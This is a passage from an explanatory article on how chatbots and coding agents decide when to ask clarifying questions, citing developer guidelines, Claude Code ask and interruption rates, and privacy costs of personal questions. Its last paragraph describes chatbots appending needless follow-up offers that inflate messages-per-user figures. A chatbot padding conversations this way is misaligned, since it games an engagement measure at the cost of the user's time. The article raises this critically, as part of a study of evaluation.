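Developers try to keep chatbots from either guessing or asking too many questions. OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024) set out rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI told them to ask when a request in a live conversation was notably unclear, but to answer without asking by default when software would process the output. Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution (2026) to ask about genuine ambiguity. It also warns that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to raise a question and keep working.

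In practice, coding agents don't often ask for clarification. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after about 46%. Many objections concern ordinary bugs, so the 46% figure doesn't show how often the agent should have asked.

Anthropic's figures are higher than those in *SWE-chat*. Cosmic, a software company that summarised them, reports that Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. Complex goals give an agent more to ask about, which could explain part of the difference. *SWE-chat* also includes only sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their work with the agent. These programmers may give clearer instructions than others, or prefer correcting a draft to answering questions.

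### Personal questions and longer chats

Some questions do harm even if the user answers them. In the earlier example, a chatbot may need to know whether someone's income is below £15,000 to decide whether they qualify for the heating grant. Asking "What is your income?" would settle this, but it also collects a figure the chatbot doesn't need. Measures based on information gain favour this more intrusive question. If 16 income bands are equally likely, learning the user's band gains 4 bits, while a yes-or-no answer about the limit gains at most 1 bit.

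A simulated user has no privacy to lose, so training with one can't teach a model that a person might refuse to answer or lie. The value rule can account for this if the penalty for asking includes the loss of privacy. The chatbot should then ask the least revealing question that resolves the ambiguity, or state the condition its answer depends on and let the user decide whether it applies. A medical chatbot may need to ask about pregnancy or drug use, so personal questions shouldn't be banned, but the chatbot should explain why it is asking.

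Other questions only prolong the conversation. A chatbot might answer a request completely and then add, "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" VagueBench's ask rate doesn't include these questions, and a company that judges its chatbot by the number of messages per user would count them as a success. A better test is to compare the result with what the user already had one message earlier.
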